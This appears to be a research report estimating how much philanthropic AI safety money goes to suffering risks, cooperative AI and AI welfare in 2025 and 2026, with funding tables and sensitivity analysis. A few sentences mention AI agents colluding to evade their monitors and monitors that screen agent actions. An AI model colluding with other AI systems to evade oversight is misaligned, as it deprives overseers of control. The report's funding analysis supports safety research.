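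The $233,264 Harvard project is further from conflict between AI systems. Its researchers are looking for ways to combine people's preferences into one policy for an AI system to follow. One method, Nash welfare, multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. Suppose policy A is worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Ben, while policy B is worth 5 to Ann and 4 to Ben. Adding favours A by 11 to 9, but multiplying favours B by 20 to 10. If Ann had reported her benefits on a scale ten times larger, both products would grow tenfold and B would still win. The researchers therefore don't need to know whether Ann's units mean the same as Ben's. This is useful work on fairness, but it would help little if two powerful AI systems threatened each other.

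Such grants are hard to add up because the Cooperative AI Foundation's accounts and grant list don't always agree. The list gives $123,682 for a Cornell project on how agents can understand and signal intentions, while the 2023 accounts record £194,277 for Cornell. That is exactly twice the listed amount at the exchange rate implied by the Stanford grant in the same accounts, so the list may show only one of two instalments.

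The list dates the Carnegie Mellon grant to 2021, but the 2023 accounts include £308,855 for the university, which is probably most of the same grant. The accounts record the $450,000 project as two equal sums, one for each university, so counting recipients makes it look like two grants.

### The $10 million call

On 11 June 2026 the foundation announced a joint call for proposals with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the call. The call, which closed on 9 August, offered up to $10 million in total, through grants of up to $300,000 and grants of up to $1 million. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* states that projects last one or two years and that universities may take no more than 10% for overheads.

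The full amount is nearly three times what the foundation spent on grants from July 2022 to the end of 2024. If the partners award all of it, they could fund ten projects of the maximum size or 33 of the minimum size.

In this call, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for research on what happens when many people and companies release AI agents that interact. Most systems with several agents still belong to a single owner, who can change all of them if something goes wrong, but nobody has that control when the agents have many owners. The call covers four areas: realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents fail, better ways for agents to establish identity, reputation and commitments, and oversight of whole populations of agents.

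The partners expected to announce awards in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation had listed none on its blog by 26 October, and searches found no announcement elsewhere. If the partners choose projects in 2026 but pay for them in 2027, the call's funding counts toward 2026 by award date but mostly toward 2027 by payment date.

The call also weakens the link between cooperative AI funding and concern about suffering. Most of the foundation's money has so far come from Macroscopic, which has suffering-focused values, but the new partners have no stated concern about s-risks. Cooperative AI funding could therefore grow several times over without anyone spending more out of concern about suffering, which would raise the middle count but not the narrow one.

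The partners give reasons that concern AI safety more generally. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) presents the call as a move beyond a decade of work on individual models. Schmidt Sciences places the call in its programmes on trustworthy AI and AI agents. One of the papers that inspired the call, Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety", considers how very capable AI might emerge from a network of specialised systems instead of a single one. That is at least as close to the usual worry about losing control of AI as to worries about bargaining and threats.

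The amount to add to the middle count also depends on who pays, and the partners haven't published their shares. For illustration only, the table is based on the four partners and Google.org paying $2 million each.

| What one counts | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The whole call | $10 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, Google.org and the foundation | $6 million |
| Schmidt Sciences and Google.org | $4 million |
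| Schmidt Sciences alone | $2 million |

The third row leaves out the foundation's share because that money probably came from Macroscopic and would already be counted. The last row also treats Google.org as company money. On this assumption, the foundation's likely income of $3 million and the new philanthropic money total $5 million to $7 million for 2026. The figure could be lower if the partners award less than the full $10 million, or higher if Schmidt Sciences is paying for most of it.

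It seems reasonable to count oversight projects as cooperative AI, even though catching agents that collude means stopping them from cooperating, because the foundation already funds PhD students who study collusion between AI agents.

### Where cooperative AI ends

The joint call is at least about safety, whereas most academic work on game theory and multi-agent learning has other purposes, such as designing auctions, coordinating robots or playing games well. This work often uses the same methods as cooperative AI research, and sometimes the same people do both.

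The Oxford grant shows how hard it can be to separate cooperative AI funding from funding for general multi-agent research. It paid for one postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt, to join Jakob Foerster's new laboratory, which studies machine learning among many agents in general. The grant clearly counts as cooperative AI funding, but it is less clear why the university salary of a colleague in the same laboratory who uses similar algorithms should not count. Two of the foundation's 2026 fellows are Foerster's students.

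The total could reasonably include funding for the whole laboratory and others like it. A method that helps two AI agents reach an agreement works just as well if a public science agency paid for it. A donor who wants to know how neglected the problem is should consider all relevant research, whatever its purpose.

The case against counting ordinary multi-agent research is stronger when the goal is to measure a share of AI safety funding. General progress in multi-agent learning can make agents better at competing and coercing as well as cooperating. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes systematic work on cooperation between AI agents as "still in its infancy", which suggests that it doesn't count decades of game theory. If ordinary multi-agent research goes into the numerator, then for consistency ordinary research on making machine learning reliable should go into the denominator, and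 the result would no longer be a share of AI safety funding in the usual sense.

The total would be much larger if it included the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the fund at more than £27 million ($34 million) and says its research will cover economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity. If game theory received a fifth of the money, counting that share as cooperative AI would add $6.8 million, more than twice the foundation's likely income for 2025. Counting the whole fund because it includes some game theory would add $34 million, more than 11 times that income. The comparison is a little unfair because the fund's total may cover several years, but even spread over three years, the whole fund would add more than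 $11 million a year.

Much of this game theory may have nothing to do with conflict between AI systems. For example, a researcher could use it to study how a person can check the work of a more capable AI, which is alignment research that shares a mathematical method with cooperative AI research.

A workable rule is to include a project if its description concerns cooperation, conflict or bargaining involving AI systems, or if it comes from a programme devoted to those subjects. Under this rule, the Oxford researcher counts but the rest of the laboratory doesn't, and a game theory project from the Alignment Project counts only if its description fits. The rule also includes the Harvard work on combining people's preferences, because the foundation paid for it, so the middle count is probably slightly too high.

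## How large is the share?

In 2025 about 0.5% of philanthropic AI safety money went to organisations and projects that aim to reduce suffering risks. Adding cooperative AI roughly doubles that to 1.1%, and adding AI welfare and work on malevolent actors brings it to about 3%. In 2026 the first two shares probably fell by half or more, even though the amounts rose, because the rest of the field grew much faster. The 3% figure is the least reliable, since nearly two-thirds of it rests on a guess about one funder, Macroscopic Ventures.

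### Adding up 2025

The narrow and middle counts start from recipients' own budgets and accounts. There are no such accounts for AI welfare or malevolent actors, so that part of the wide count starts from Macroscopic's budget. Each count in the table builds on the one before it. Pounds are converted at $1.26.

| Item | 2025 ($m) |
|---|---|
| CLR's expected income | 2.49 |
| Center for Reducing Suffering's usual budget | 0.13 |
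| **Narrow count** | **2.6** |
| Cooperative AI Foundation's likely income | 3.00 |
| The foundation's grant to CLR, already in CLR's income | −0.05 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to Modeling Cooperation | 0.07 |
| Half of the same fund's grant to Alignment of Complex Systems in Prague | 0.35 |
| **Middle count** | **6.0** |
| Macroscopic's other grants for AI welfare and against misuse | 10.70 |
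| Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to Compassion in Machine Learning | 0.08 |
| **Wide count** | **16.8** |

The $10.7 million figure depends on several assumptions. Macroscopic's part of the wide count is about $20 million if its governance grants are classified by motive and $10 million if they are classified by subject. The estimate starts from the midpoint, $15 million, and subtracts about $3.0 million that went to the Cooperative AI Foundation and perhaps $1.3 million that went to CLR, because the table already includes both.

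On these figures, Macroscopic supplied $4.3 million of the middle count, or 14% of its budget for the year. That is within the range of a tenth to a third that its old promises suggested, which is mildly reassuring.

### One dollar in three records

The $0.05 million subtraction is tiny, but this kind of overlap can distort the total badly. Macroscopic funds the Cooperative AI Foundation, which awarded £74,344 (about $94,000) to Mia Taylor at CLR to study spite.

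The money for that grant appears in three records, first in Macroscopic's giving, then in the foundation's grants and finally in CLR's income. Adding the records would count the same $94,000 three times, for a total of about $281,000. Individual dollars can't be traced through a bank account, but almost all of the foundation's income has come from Macroscopic. The grant covers 2025 and 2026, so half of it, or about $0.05 million, falls in each year.

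The same thing happens on a larger scale if someone adds up every relevant record for the middle count. The next table assumes the foundation made as many grants in 2025 as in 2024.

| Record | 2025 ($m) |
|---|---|
| Macroscopic's payments to the Cooperative AI Foundation and CLR | 4.30 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, with half for the Prague group | 0.62 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation's grants | 1.30 |
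| CLR's income | 2.49 |
| Center for Reducing Suffering's budget | 0.13 |
| **Total before netting** | **8.84** |
| Remove the foundation's grants, which Macroscopic paid for | −1.30 |
| Remove money from these three funders that is also in CLR's income | −1.55 |
| **Total after netting** | **5.99** |

Without netting, the middle count would be nearly 50% too high, and its share of AI safety money would be 1.6% instead of 1.1%. Most of the error would come from counting both CLR's income and the grants that make it up. The chain through the foundation to Taylor would account for less than $0.1 million of the error.

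The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) bars the CLR Fund from making grants to CLR itself, so the Fund doesn't add another loop. The Fund's one grant in 2025 is too small to show in the table.

### Low, central and high figures for 2025

The low versions of the narrow and middle figures count the charities' spending rather than their income. CLR planned to spend $1.9 million in 2025 and save the rest of its income. The Cooperative AI Foundation spent $2.2 million in 2024. The low figure assumes it spent the same amount the next year, and leaves out the Prague group.

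The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has received more than it expected in some years and less in others, so its 2025 budget could be too high or too low. For 2024, its median forecast was £2.3 million and its more ambitious budget was £3.0 million, but it received £2.17 million for its own work. In 2023, it received 58% more than it had budgeted for. The high narrow figure is based on the assumption that CLR's income also exceeded its budget by 58% in 2025, which would have brought it $3.9 million.

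For the high middle figure, Macroscopic gives a third of its budget, $10 million, to suffering risks and cooperative AI. The other $3.7 million includes every doubtful grant from elsewhere:

- $1.1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- $1.2 million from CLR's unnamed donors
- $0.8 million from Coefficient Giving to the InterACT Lab at Berkeley
- about $0.5 million for the Toronto study of sanctions
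- $0.1 million for the Center for Reducing Suffering

The wide count's range depends mainly on Macroscopic. The low figure includes $6.7 million from Macroscopic, on the assumption that it put a third of its $30 million into companies and that only a third of the rest counts. Other funders add $1.1 million. The high figure raises Macroscopic's part to $20 million and adds $2.5 million for the projects on Longview's digital sentience list and about $0.4 million of borderline grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

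The denominators are the $566 million total from Manifund's Bulletin and $300 million, the middle of the estimated range for takeover-focused funding.

| Count | Estimate | Amount | Share of all AI safety money | One dollar in | Compared with takeover-focused money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Low | $2.0m | 0.35% | 280 | 0.7% |
| | Central | $2.6m | 0.46% | 220 | 0.9% |
| | High | $4.1m | 0.72% | 140 | 1.4% |
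| Middle | Low | $4.2m | 0.74% | 130 | 1.4% |
| | Central | $6.0m | 1.1% | 94 | 2.0% |
| | High | $13.7m | 2.4% | 41 | 4.6% |
| Wide | Low | $7.8m | 1.4% | 73 | 2.6% |
| | Central | $16.8m | 3.0% | 34 | 5.6% |
| | High | $26.5m | 4.7% | 21 | 8.8% |

In the central case, donors spent about $115 on preventing AI takeover for every dollar they gave to groups that aim to reduce suffering risks. The ratio is 50 to 1 for the middle count and 18 to 1 for the wide count. These ratios are less certain than the shares of all AI safety money, because takeover-focused funding could have been anywhere from $220 million to $390 million.

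About $1 million of the central numerators, from CLR's unnamed donors and the Center for Reducing Suffering, isn't in Manifund's total. Strictly, it belongs in the denominator too, but adding it would not change any central percentage in the table.

Counting only public grants with a stated amount gives a much smaller share. Under the narrow count, those grants totaled about $250,000 in 2025, or 0.04% of AI safety funding.

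### The top of the range

One way to test the high figures is to count everything Macroscopic gives. Its $30 million would be 5.3% of the 2025 total, and $100 million would be 5.4% of the total expected for 2026. This overcounts, because some of the money pays for work outside all three counts.

But it isn't an upper limit, because other funders also give to these fields. Adding the $6.5 million that the high wide figure includes from other sources, and all of the Long-Term Future Fund's $1.2 million, gives $37.7 million, or 6.7% of the 2025 total. The same method gives about $115 million for 2026, or 6.2%. Either share could be higher only if there are sizeable unpublished grants, or if the definition includes much more of general AI safety or multi-agent research.

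The Navigation Fund, which partners with Longview and Macroscopic on digital sentience, is one possible source of unpublished grants. It once announced a plan to give $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund thinks the plan never materialised and leaves the fund out of its table. Any AI welfare grants the fund made in 2025 are therefore missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

### A tentative table for 2026

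No recipient has accounts for 2026 yet, so the central figures are mostly 2025 amounts plus known plans. The narrow count is based on the assumptions that CLR will repeat its 2025 income and raise the extra $400,000 it asked for, and that the Center for Reducing Suffering will get the $200,000 it said it needed.

The middle count adds $3 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million of new philanthropic money from the joint call on multi-agent safety. The estimate for the joint call is halfway between the $2 million that Schmidt Sciences would pay if the backers split the cost equally and the $4 million that it and Google.org would pay together. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's larger grants add another $0.9 million.

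| Addition | Calculation ($m) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | 2.49 + 0.40 + 0.20 | 3.1 |
| Cooperative AI | 3.00 + 3.00 + 0.90 − 0.05 | 9.9 |
| AI welfare and malevolent actors | 45.70 + 0.46 | 56.1 |

The $45.7 million assumes that half of Macroscopic's $100 million belongs in the wide count, the same fraction as in 2025. It is what remains of that half after subtracting Macroscopic's likely support for CLR and the foundation. This is the weakest number in the calculation because nothing published so far shows $45 million of grants for these purposes.

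| Count | Estimate | Amount | Share of all AI safety money | One dollar in | Compared with takeover-focused money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Low | $2.0m | 0.11% | 930 | 0.2% |
| | Central | $3.1m | 0.17% | 600 | 0.3% |
| | High | $6.5m | 0.35% | 280 | 0.7% |
| Middle | Low | $4.3m | 0.23% | 430 | 0.5% |
| | Central | $9.9m | 0.53% | 190 | 1.1% |
| | High | $41.1m | 2.2% | 45 | 4.6% |
| Wide | Low | $15.0m | 0.81% | 120 | 1.7% |
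| | Central | $56.1m | 3.0% | 33 | 6.2% |
| | High | $78.1m | 4.2% | 24 | 8.7% |

The denominators are $1,852 million for all AI safety money and $900 million for the takeover-focused part. The low narrow and middle figures are again based on the charities' recent spending, and on the assumption that the joint call pays out nothing before 2027. The low wide figure is based on Macroscopic spending only $60 million, a third of it on investments.

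The high narrow figure assumes that Macroscopic's support for CLR grows as fast as its budget, from $1.6 million to $5.3 million. CLR would struggle to spend that, since it plans to hire only three to five people in 2026. The high middle and wide figures use the same fractions of Macroscopic's budget as in 2025, a third and two-thirds.

Lightcone Commons could add a little to all three counts. Groups working on suffering risks got 0.57% of the funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If they got the same share of Lightcone Commons' $45 million first round, they would receive about $260,000.

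The 2026 denominator also includes money that has been promised but not yet paid. Manifund reports that the OpenAI Foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes by late September, less than the $250 million that the Bulletin expects it to give to AI safety alone by the end of the year. Counting only payments would therefore probably make the total smaller and the share slightly larger. Removing the overlaps between the Bulletin's rows would also raise the 2026 shares, but by less than a thirtieth of their value.

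### More dollars, smaller share

From 2025 to 2026, the central narrow count rose by about a fifth, but its share fell by nearly two-thirds because the field grew to 3.3 times its previous size. To keep their 2025 shares, the narrow count would have had to reach about $8.5 million in 2026 and the middle count nearly $20 million.

| Count | Change in dollars | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
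| Narrow | +$0.5m (up a fifth) | 0.46% | 0.17% |
| Middle | +$3.9m (up two-thirds) | 1.1% | 0.53% |
| Wide | +$39.3m (more than tripled) | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The wide share stays level only because the estimate counts half of Macroscopic's budget in both years, and that budget grew about as fast as the field. If Macroscopic spent most of the new money on animal welfare or on governance grants that count only by motive, the wide share fell too.

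CLR expected less income in 2025 than it received in 2024. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Center on Long-Term Risk* puts its total income for 2024, including gifts to the CLR Fund, at £2.31 million ($2.9 million). Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding more than doubled between those two years. CLR's income equaled 1.7% of those commitments in 2024, and its expected income equaled 0.7% in 2025. If CLR's income had stayed at $2.9 million, the 2025 share would still have been only 0.8%, so the growth of other AI safety funding explains most of the decline.

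A falling share may matter less to a charity than a falling income. CLR can employ the same number of researchers on $3 million whether the field spends $566 million or $1.85 billion. But it recruits from the same pool as organisations whose budgets are growing much faster, and a donor comparing neglected causes would want to know that the gap has widened.

### Published counts of people

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this share in dollars, and the closest figures are counts of people. In *'S-risks'*, an 80,000 Hours profile dated 16 September 2022, Hilton estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on reducing suffering risks. He doesn't explain how he arrived at that number or whether it includes students and part-time researchers.

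Fifty people would be far more than the dozen or so at the two charities around that time. The others could have been students, CLR Fund grantees, academics or volunteers. The 2025 narrow count divided by 50 is $52,000 a person, which is too little to employ them all full time at CLR's salaries and overheads. The two figures are compatible if many of these people worked part-time or were paid by universities and companies, whose spending is outside the philanthropic total. Hilton's number is also an upper limit, so the real one may have been much lower.

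80,000 Hours lists CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering as the key organisations in the field, the same two that make up the narrow count. It describes cooperative AI as one kind of work that could help, but doesn't count the people who do it among the 50.

For cooperative AI, the nearest figures are staff counts from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). It lists about 10 full-time researchers working on theory for aligning several AI systems and another 10 to 15 working on tools for the same purpose. Across all subjects with figures, the low estimates add up to about 1,100 people and the high estimates to about 2,900. The two multi-agent subjects therefore make up between 0.9% and 1.8% of the staff.

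Cooperative AI made up about $3.4 million of the middle count in 2025, or 0.6% of AI safety money, so its share of people looks somewhat larger than its share of funding. One reason may be that cooperative AI relies heavily on PhD students and university researchers, who cost less than engineers at large safety organisations. The review also leaves out policy work, which is part of the $566 million, and includes researchers paid by companies and governments.

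These staff figures are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and weren't specialists in most of the subjects. The same person can appear under several headings, as Caspar Oesterheld does under both multi-agent headings, and the entries for the AI companies have no staff numbers. The review also has no heading for suffering risks. It lists CLR under work on shaping the characters of AI models, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can't be used to check the narrow count.

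## What could make these estimates wrong?

The 2025 estimates depend most on what is counted, and then on the choice of denominator. Most gaps in the grant databases matter much less, because the main charities' own accounts already include money missing from the databases.

### One change at a time

Each row of the table changes one assumption behind the middle count's 1.1% share and keeps the others fixed. The rows are sorted by the gap between the two resulting shares, largest first.

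| Assumption | Lower version | Share | Higher version | Share | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which work counts | Narrow count | 0.46% | Wide count | 3.0% | 2.5 |
| Denominator | Add companies and governments | 0.41% | Takeover-focused money only | 2.0% | 1.6 |
| Subjects hidden by general support | A third of CLR's work is ordinary alignment | 0.91% | 1% of all other AI safety money pays for multi-agent work | 2.0% | 1.1 |
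| Macroscopic's giving | Central estimate | 1.1% | A third of its budget goes to these fields | 2.1% | 1.0 |
| Timing | Count Macroscopic's 2021 promise in 2021 | 0.54% | Spread Coefficient Giving's grants over two years | 1.3% | 0.8 |
| The charities' finances | Count spending, not income | 0.81% | CLR beats its budget by 58%, as in 2023 | 1.3% | 0.5 |
| Private and unpublished money | $50 million missing from the denominator | 0.97% | 11% of the money for these fields is unpublished | 1.2% | 0.2 |
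| Coefficient Giving's total | Its two funds' grant lists | 1.1% | Its own lower figure | 1.2% | 0.1 |
| The Prague research group | Leave it out | 1.0% | Count all its money | 1.1% | 0.1 |

The order of the middle rows is uncertain because it depends on the size of the change tested. If 0.5% of other AI safety money pays for multi-agent work, rather than 1%, the third row drops below the timing row. If Coefficient Giving gave 1% of its 2025 money to these fields through unpublished grants, which is unlikely, the share would be 1.8% and the row for unpublished grants would move up the table.

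Macroscopic's row has no lower version because the middle count starts from what CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation received. If Macroscopic gave them less than estimated, someone else must have given more. Only grants to other recipients could change the total.

The wide count could be off by much more, because it relies on the assumption that half of Macroscopic's $30 million went to work in one of the three counts. If the amount was $6.7 million instead of $15 million, the wide share falls to 1.5%, and if it was $20 million, the share rises to 3.9%. That range of 2.4 points is almost as large as the gap between the narrow and wide counts.

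### A promise from 2021

Counting money in the year it was promised can overstate that year's spending. Macroscopic promised the Cooperative AI Foundation $15 million in May 2021, but the EA Forum describes the money as an endowment for grants, scholarships and events, so there was no reason to expect the foundation to spend it all in one year.

Suppose the foundation receives the money in six equal parts from 2021 to 2026, and other donors gave $80 million to AI safety in 2021. (The $80 million is McAleese's estimate for 2023, used here as a stand-in.)

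| Method | Share in 2021 | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the whole promise in 2021 | 15.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Count $2.5 million a year | 3.0% | 0.44% | 0.14% |

Under the first method, cooperative AI looks like a major part of the field for one year and then disappears. Under the second, it has a small share that shrinks as other funding grows. The first method is a fair measure of what a funder decided in 2021, but the second is a better measure of how much research people could do in 2025.

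The 2025 estimate is close to the second method because it includes the foundation's likely income of $3 million. Counting money by the date it was promised would remove that income and lower the middle estimate of the share to 0.54%.

The denominator, by contrast, mostly counts each grant in full in the year it was awarded. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists an $11 million grant from Open Philanthropy to CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, entirely under 2021, although it covered five years. When a field is growing quickly, counting grants this way makes the year's total much larger than what recipients have available to spend. The 1.1% estimate is therefore probably a little too low, because it is roughly a year's income divided by roughly a year's new grant commitments.

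Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. A rough correction is to assume that every grant lasts two years, with half the money falling in each. The 2025 figure would then be the average of the 2024 and 2025 commitments, which is 26% lower. Reducing the $409 million in the field total by the same percentage would lower that total to about $460 million and raise the middle share to 1.3%. For 2026, the correction raises the share from 0.53% to 0.65%. The share still halves from 2025 to 2026, so the fall isn't an artefact of how Coefficient Giving dates its grants.

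### What general support hides

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes its 2026 grants to CLR and the Center for AI Safety as "General support" and doesn't say what the staff at either organization will work on.

Whether research is classified by subject or by motive can make the share too high or too low. Some of CLR's research, such as its work on emergent misalignment, could be classified as ordinary alignment research. If a third of its work were like that, classifying by subject would lower the middle share to 0.91% and the narrow share to 0.32%. All of CLR's work would still count if it were classified by motive.

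Errors in the other direction, from missing relevant work, could be much larger. An organisation that mainly works on takeover might have one researcher testing whether several AI systems would collude to evade their monitors, or another studying whether a model has welfare. The records would still list its grant as general support for a takeover-focused group. About $560 million of the 2025 total lies outside the middle count. If 1% of that funded such work, the count would miss $5.6 million, more than twice CLR's expected income for the year.

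The estimates therefore probably miss more relevant work funded by general support than they overcount. The *Shallow review* found that people working on multi-agent subjects made up 0.9% to 1.8% of technical safety staff. But some of them work on projects already in the middle count, and the $566 million also pays for policy and training, so half a percent may be a better guess than 1%. Using half a percent would raise the middle share to about 1.6%.

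Counts of people have the same problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* relies on guesses about what fraction of each non-technical organisation's staff worked on AI safety, and its author acknowledges in the comments that some of these may be too high. Estimating how much of that work concerns AI welfare or cooperation would require a further guess.

### Company and government safety work

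Including spending by AI companies and governments could double or nearly triple the 2025 total used as the denominator. No company publishes what it spends on safety, so that spending has to be estimated from staff numbers and a few facts about computing.

McAleese estimated that four companies spend $32 million a year on safety (range $19 million to $54 million). He multiplied the size of each safety team by roughly twice a typical salary, to allow for offices, computing and other costs. His estimate is now far too low. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 to 400 people, McAleese's figure of $600,000 for each employee at OpenAI or Anthropic gives about $200 million a year.

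Computing for safety research may now cost more than the staff. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni) reports that about 6% of Anthropic's AI research computing went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) estimates that the company's total computing spending, which covers more than research, was $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Fourfold yearly growth from the 2023 figure implies about $7 billion in 2025 and $28 billion in 2026.

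Much of that computing serves customers. If research uses half, and the 6% safety share applies to both years, Anthropic's safety computing cost about $0.2 billion in 2025 and will cost $0.8 billion in 2026. The 6% is deliberately conservative, since Anthropic classified work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that computing is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people. The 6% also comes from a single week, which is weak evidence for two years.

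The lower company figures below include only the staff and Anthropic's computing. The higher ones assume that all other AI companies together spend twice as much on safety computing as Anthropic does, which would be $0.4 billion for 2025. OpenAI alone reportedly had costs of $34 billion that year (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*), so the assumption isn't unreasonably high.

| Source of money | 2025 ($bn) | 2026 ($bn) |
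|---|---|---|
| Philanthropists | 0.57 | 1.85 |
| AI companies | 0.4–0.8 | 1.0–2.7 |
| Governments | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **1.1–1.5** | **3.0–4.7** |
| **Middle count's share** | **0.41–0.56%** | **0.21–0.34%** |

The government row is mostly the UK AI Security Institute, plus a little for other countries. The institute's parent department, DSIT (2025), allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The row is already out of date. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026, though most of that will presumably arrive after 2026.

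The estimates also depend on whether donated computing counts as funding. Manifund notes that Nvidia committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Including it would add $50 million a year at Nvidia's own valuation, though supplying the chips may cost Nvidia much less.

Published research is not a reliable measure of spending. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used an AI model to classify 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind based on their titles. One commenter pointed out that the count missed many posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another objected that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety makes up a larger share of their publications than of their research. Finke had already called the link between publications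 and actual effort dubious.

Some people would exclude company spending from the estimates on principle. A commenter on Finke's post thinks none of the companies' safety work could prevent extinction and that the world would be slightly safer if they had no safety teams. A milder objection is that companies need some of this work to sell reliable products and would pay for it even if nobody worried about catastrophe. A donor asking how neglected a problem is would still count that spending.

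If the denominator includes company and government spending, the numerator should include their research on cooperation and conflict between AI systems. The shares in the table assume there is none. If 1% of the new money in 2025 paid for such research, the middle share would be about 1.0%, almost the same as before that money was added. So the wider denominator makes cooperative AI look more neglected only if companies and governments give it a smaller part of their budgets than philanthropists do. This correction adds nothing to the narrow count, because neither companies nor governments say they aim to reduce suffering risks, so its 2025 share still falls to about 0.2%.

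Some safety work involves many AI agents but shouldn't count as cooperative AI. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any one time, and a monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out. This is safety work, but one owner controls all the agents, and nobody is studying how they bargain or keep agreements. Google DeepMind's part of the joint call on multi-agent safety clearly counts.

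### Private donors and anonymous grants

The narrow and middle shares are probably slightly too high because they count private donations inconsistently. The numerator includes about $1 million from donors to CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering who don't appear in funders' records. The denominator adds up known funders, so it misses most private gifts to the rest of AI safety. It also misses some institutions, such as Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations and offers nonprofits up to $3 million each but publishes no yearly total.

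If the total for AI safety funding were missing $50 million, the middle estimate of the share would fall only from 1.1% to 0.97%. Uncounted funding lowers the share if less than 1.1% of it goes to suffering risks and cooperative AI. That seems likely, because the estimate already includes private gifts to the two main suffering-risk charities.

One large gift could make these estimates wrong. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave $15.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for warning about AI takeover. A gift of that size to a similar group in 2025 would have lowered the middle estimate of the share by less than a twentieth of its value, but giving it to a suffering-risk charity would have raised the estimate to 3.7%. CLR's 2025 figure is a budget, so it would not include an unexpected donation, although the audited accounts will.

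Anonymous grants from known funders can make the estimated share too low, because the funder's total usually includes the money but nobody can tell that it belongs in the numerator. The best evidence on their size is a Long-Term Future Fund report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues on grants up to April 2023. Fifty-two grantees asked the fund not to report publicly on their grants, which were worth $1.41 million, or 11% of the $13.0 million the fund recommended. These grants averaged about $27,000, compared with $37,000 for all the grants it paid.

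Some of those 52 may have concerned suffering risks, but 11% of what the fund gave in 2025 is only about $130,000. Even if 11% of all money for suffering risks and cooperative AI were unpublished, the middle estimate of their share would rise only to 1.2%.

Unpublished grants probably affect the wide count more than private donors do. Longview's money is in the denominator, but the central estimate includes nothing from its private fund for digital sentience. If donors funded every project on the $2.5 million list that Longview announced, the wide share would be 3.4% instead of 3.0%.

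### What a better estimate would need

The most useful document would be a complete list of Macroscopic's grants, which would replace the $10.7 million guess in the wide count. It would give the date, amount and purpose of each grant, and list investments separately. Manifund already draws on a grants page from Macroscopic, so the new list could build on that. It would also be short, because Macroscopic's grants start at about $100,000. At that size, $30 million could cover at most 300 grants, and it probably covered far fewer.

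Project-level budgets, even rough ones, would show how organisations spend general support. If the 20 or so largest recipients each reported what percentage of staff time went to multi-agent work, AI welfare and suffering risks, that would be enough to test whether the hidden share is closer to 0% or 1%. CLR and the Prague group could likewise report the share of staff time they spend on ordinary alignment. Organisations might reasonably object that research doesn't divide so neatly, but a rough answer from someone inside would be better than an outsider's guess from a website.

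The third improvement is for two people to classify the same grants without seeing each other's answers. The 2025 lists of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's two funds contain 340 grants. At five minutes per grant, each person would need less than 30 hours. The data are easy to get because Manifund's *Announcing Trace* offers a download of every grant in its database. It also invites corrections.

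The two readers should record motive and subject separately, so that anyone could redo the three counts under a different rule. They should report agreement as a share of the grants that at least one of them marked as relevant, because so few grants are relevant that agreement across all of them will be high anyway. For example, if each reader marks five grants out of 100, and three of these are the same, they agree on 96 of the 100 but on only three of the seven that at least one of them marked. They should also report the amount of money in dispute, because a disagreement over the Prague group's $706,000 matters more than several over student grants.

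Company spending would remain the hardest part to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish figures on how they divide their computing. If other companies published them too, and added safety staff and budgets, the widest denominator would involve much less guesswork. The narrow count doesn't depend on these figures, and CLR's audited accounts for 2025 should resolve most of its uncertainty.
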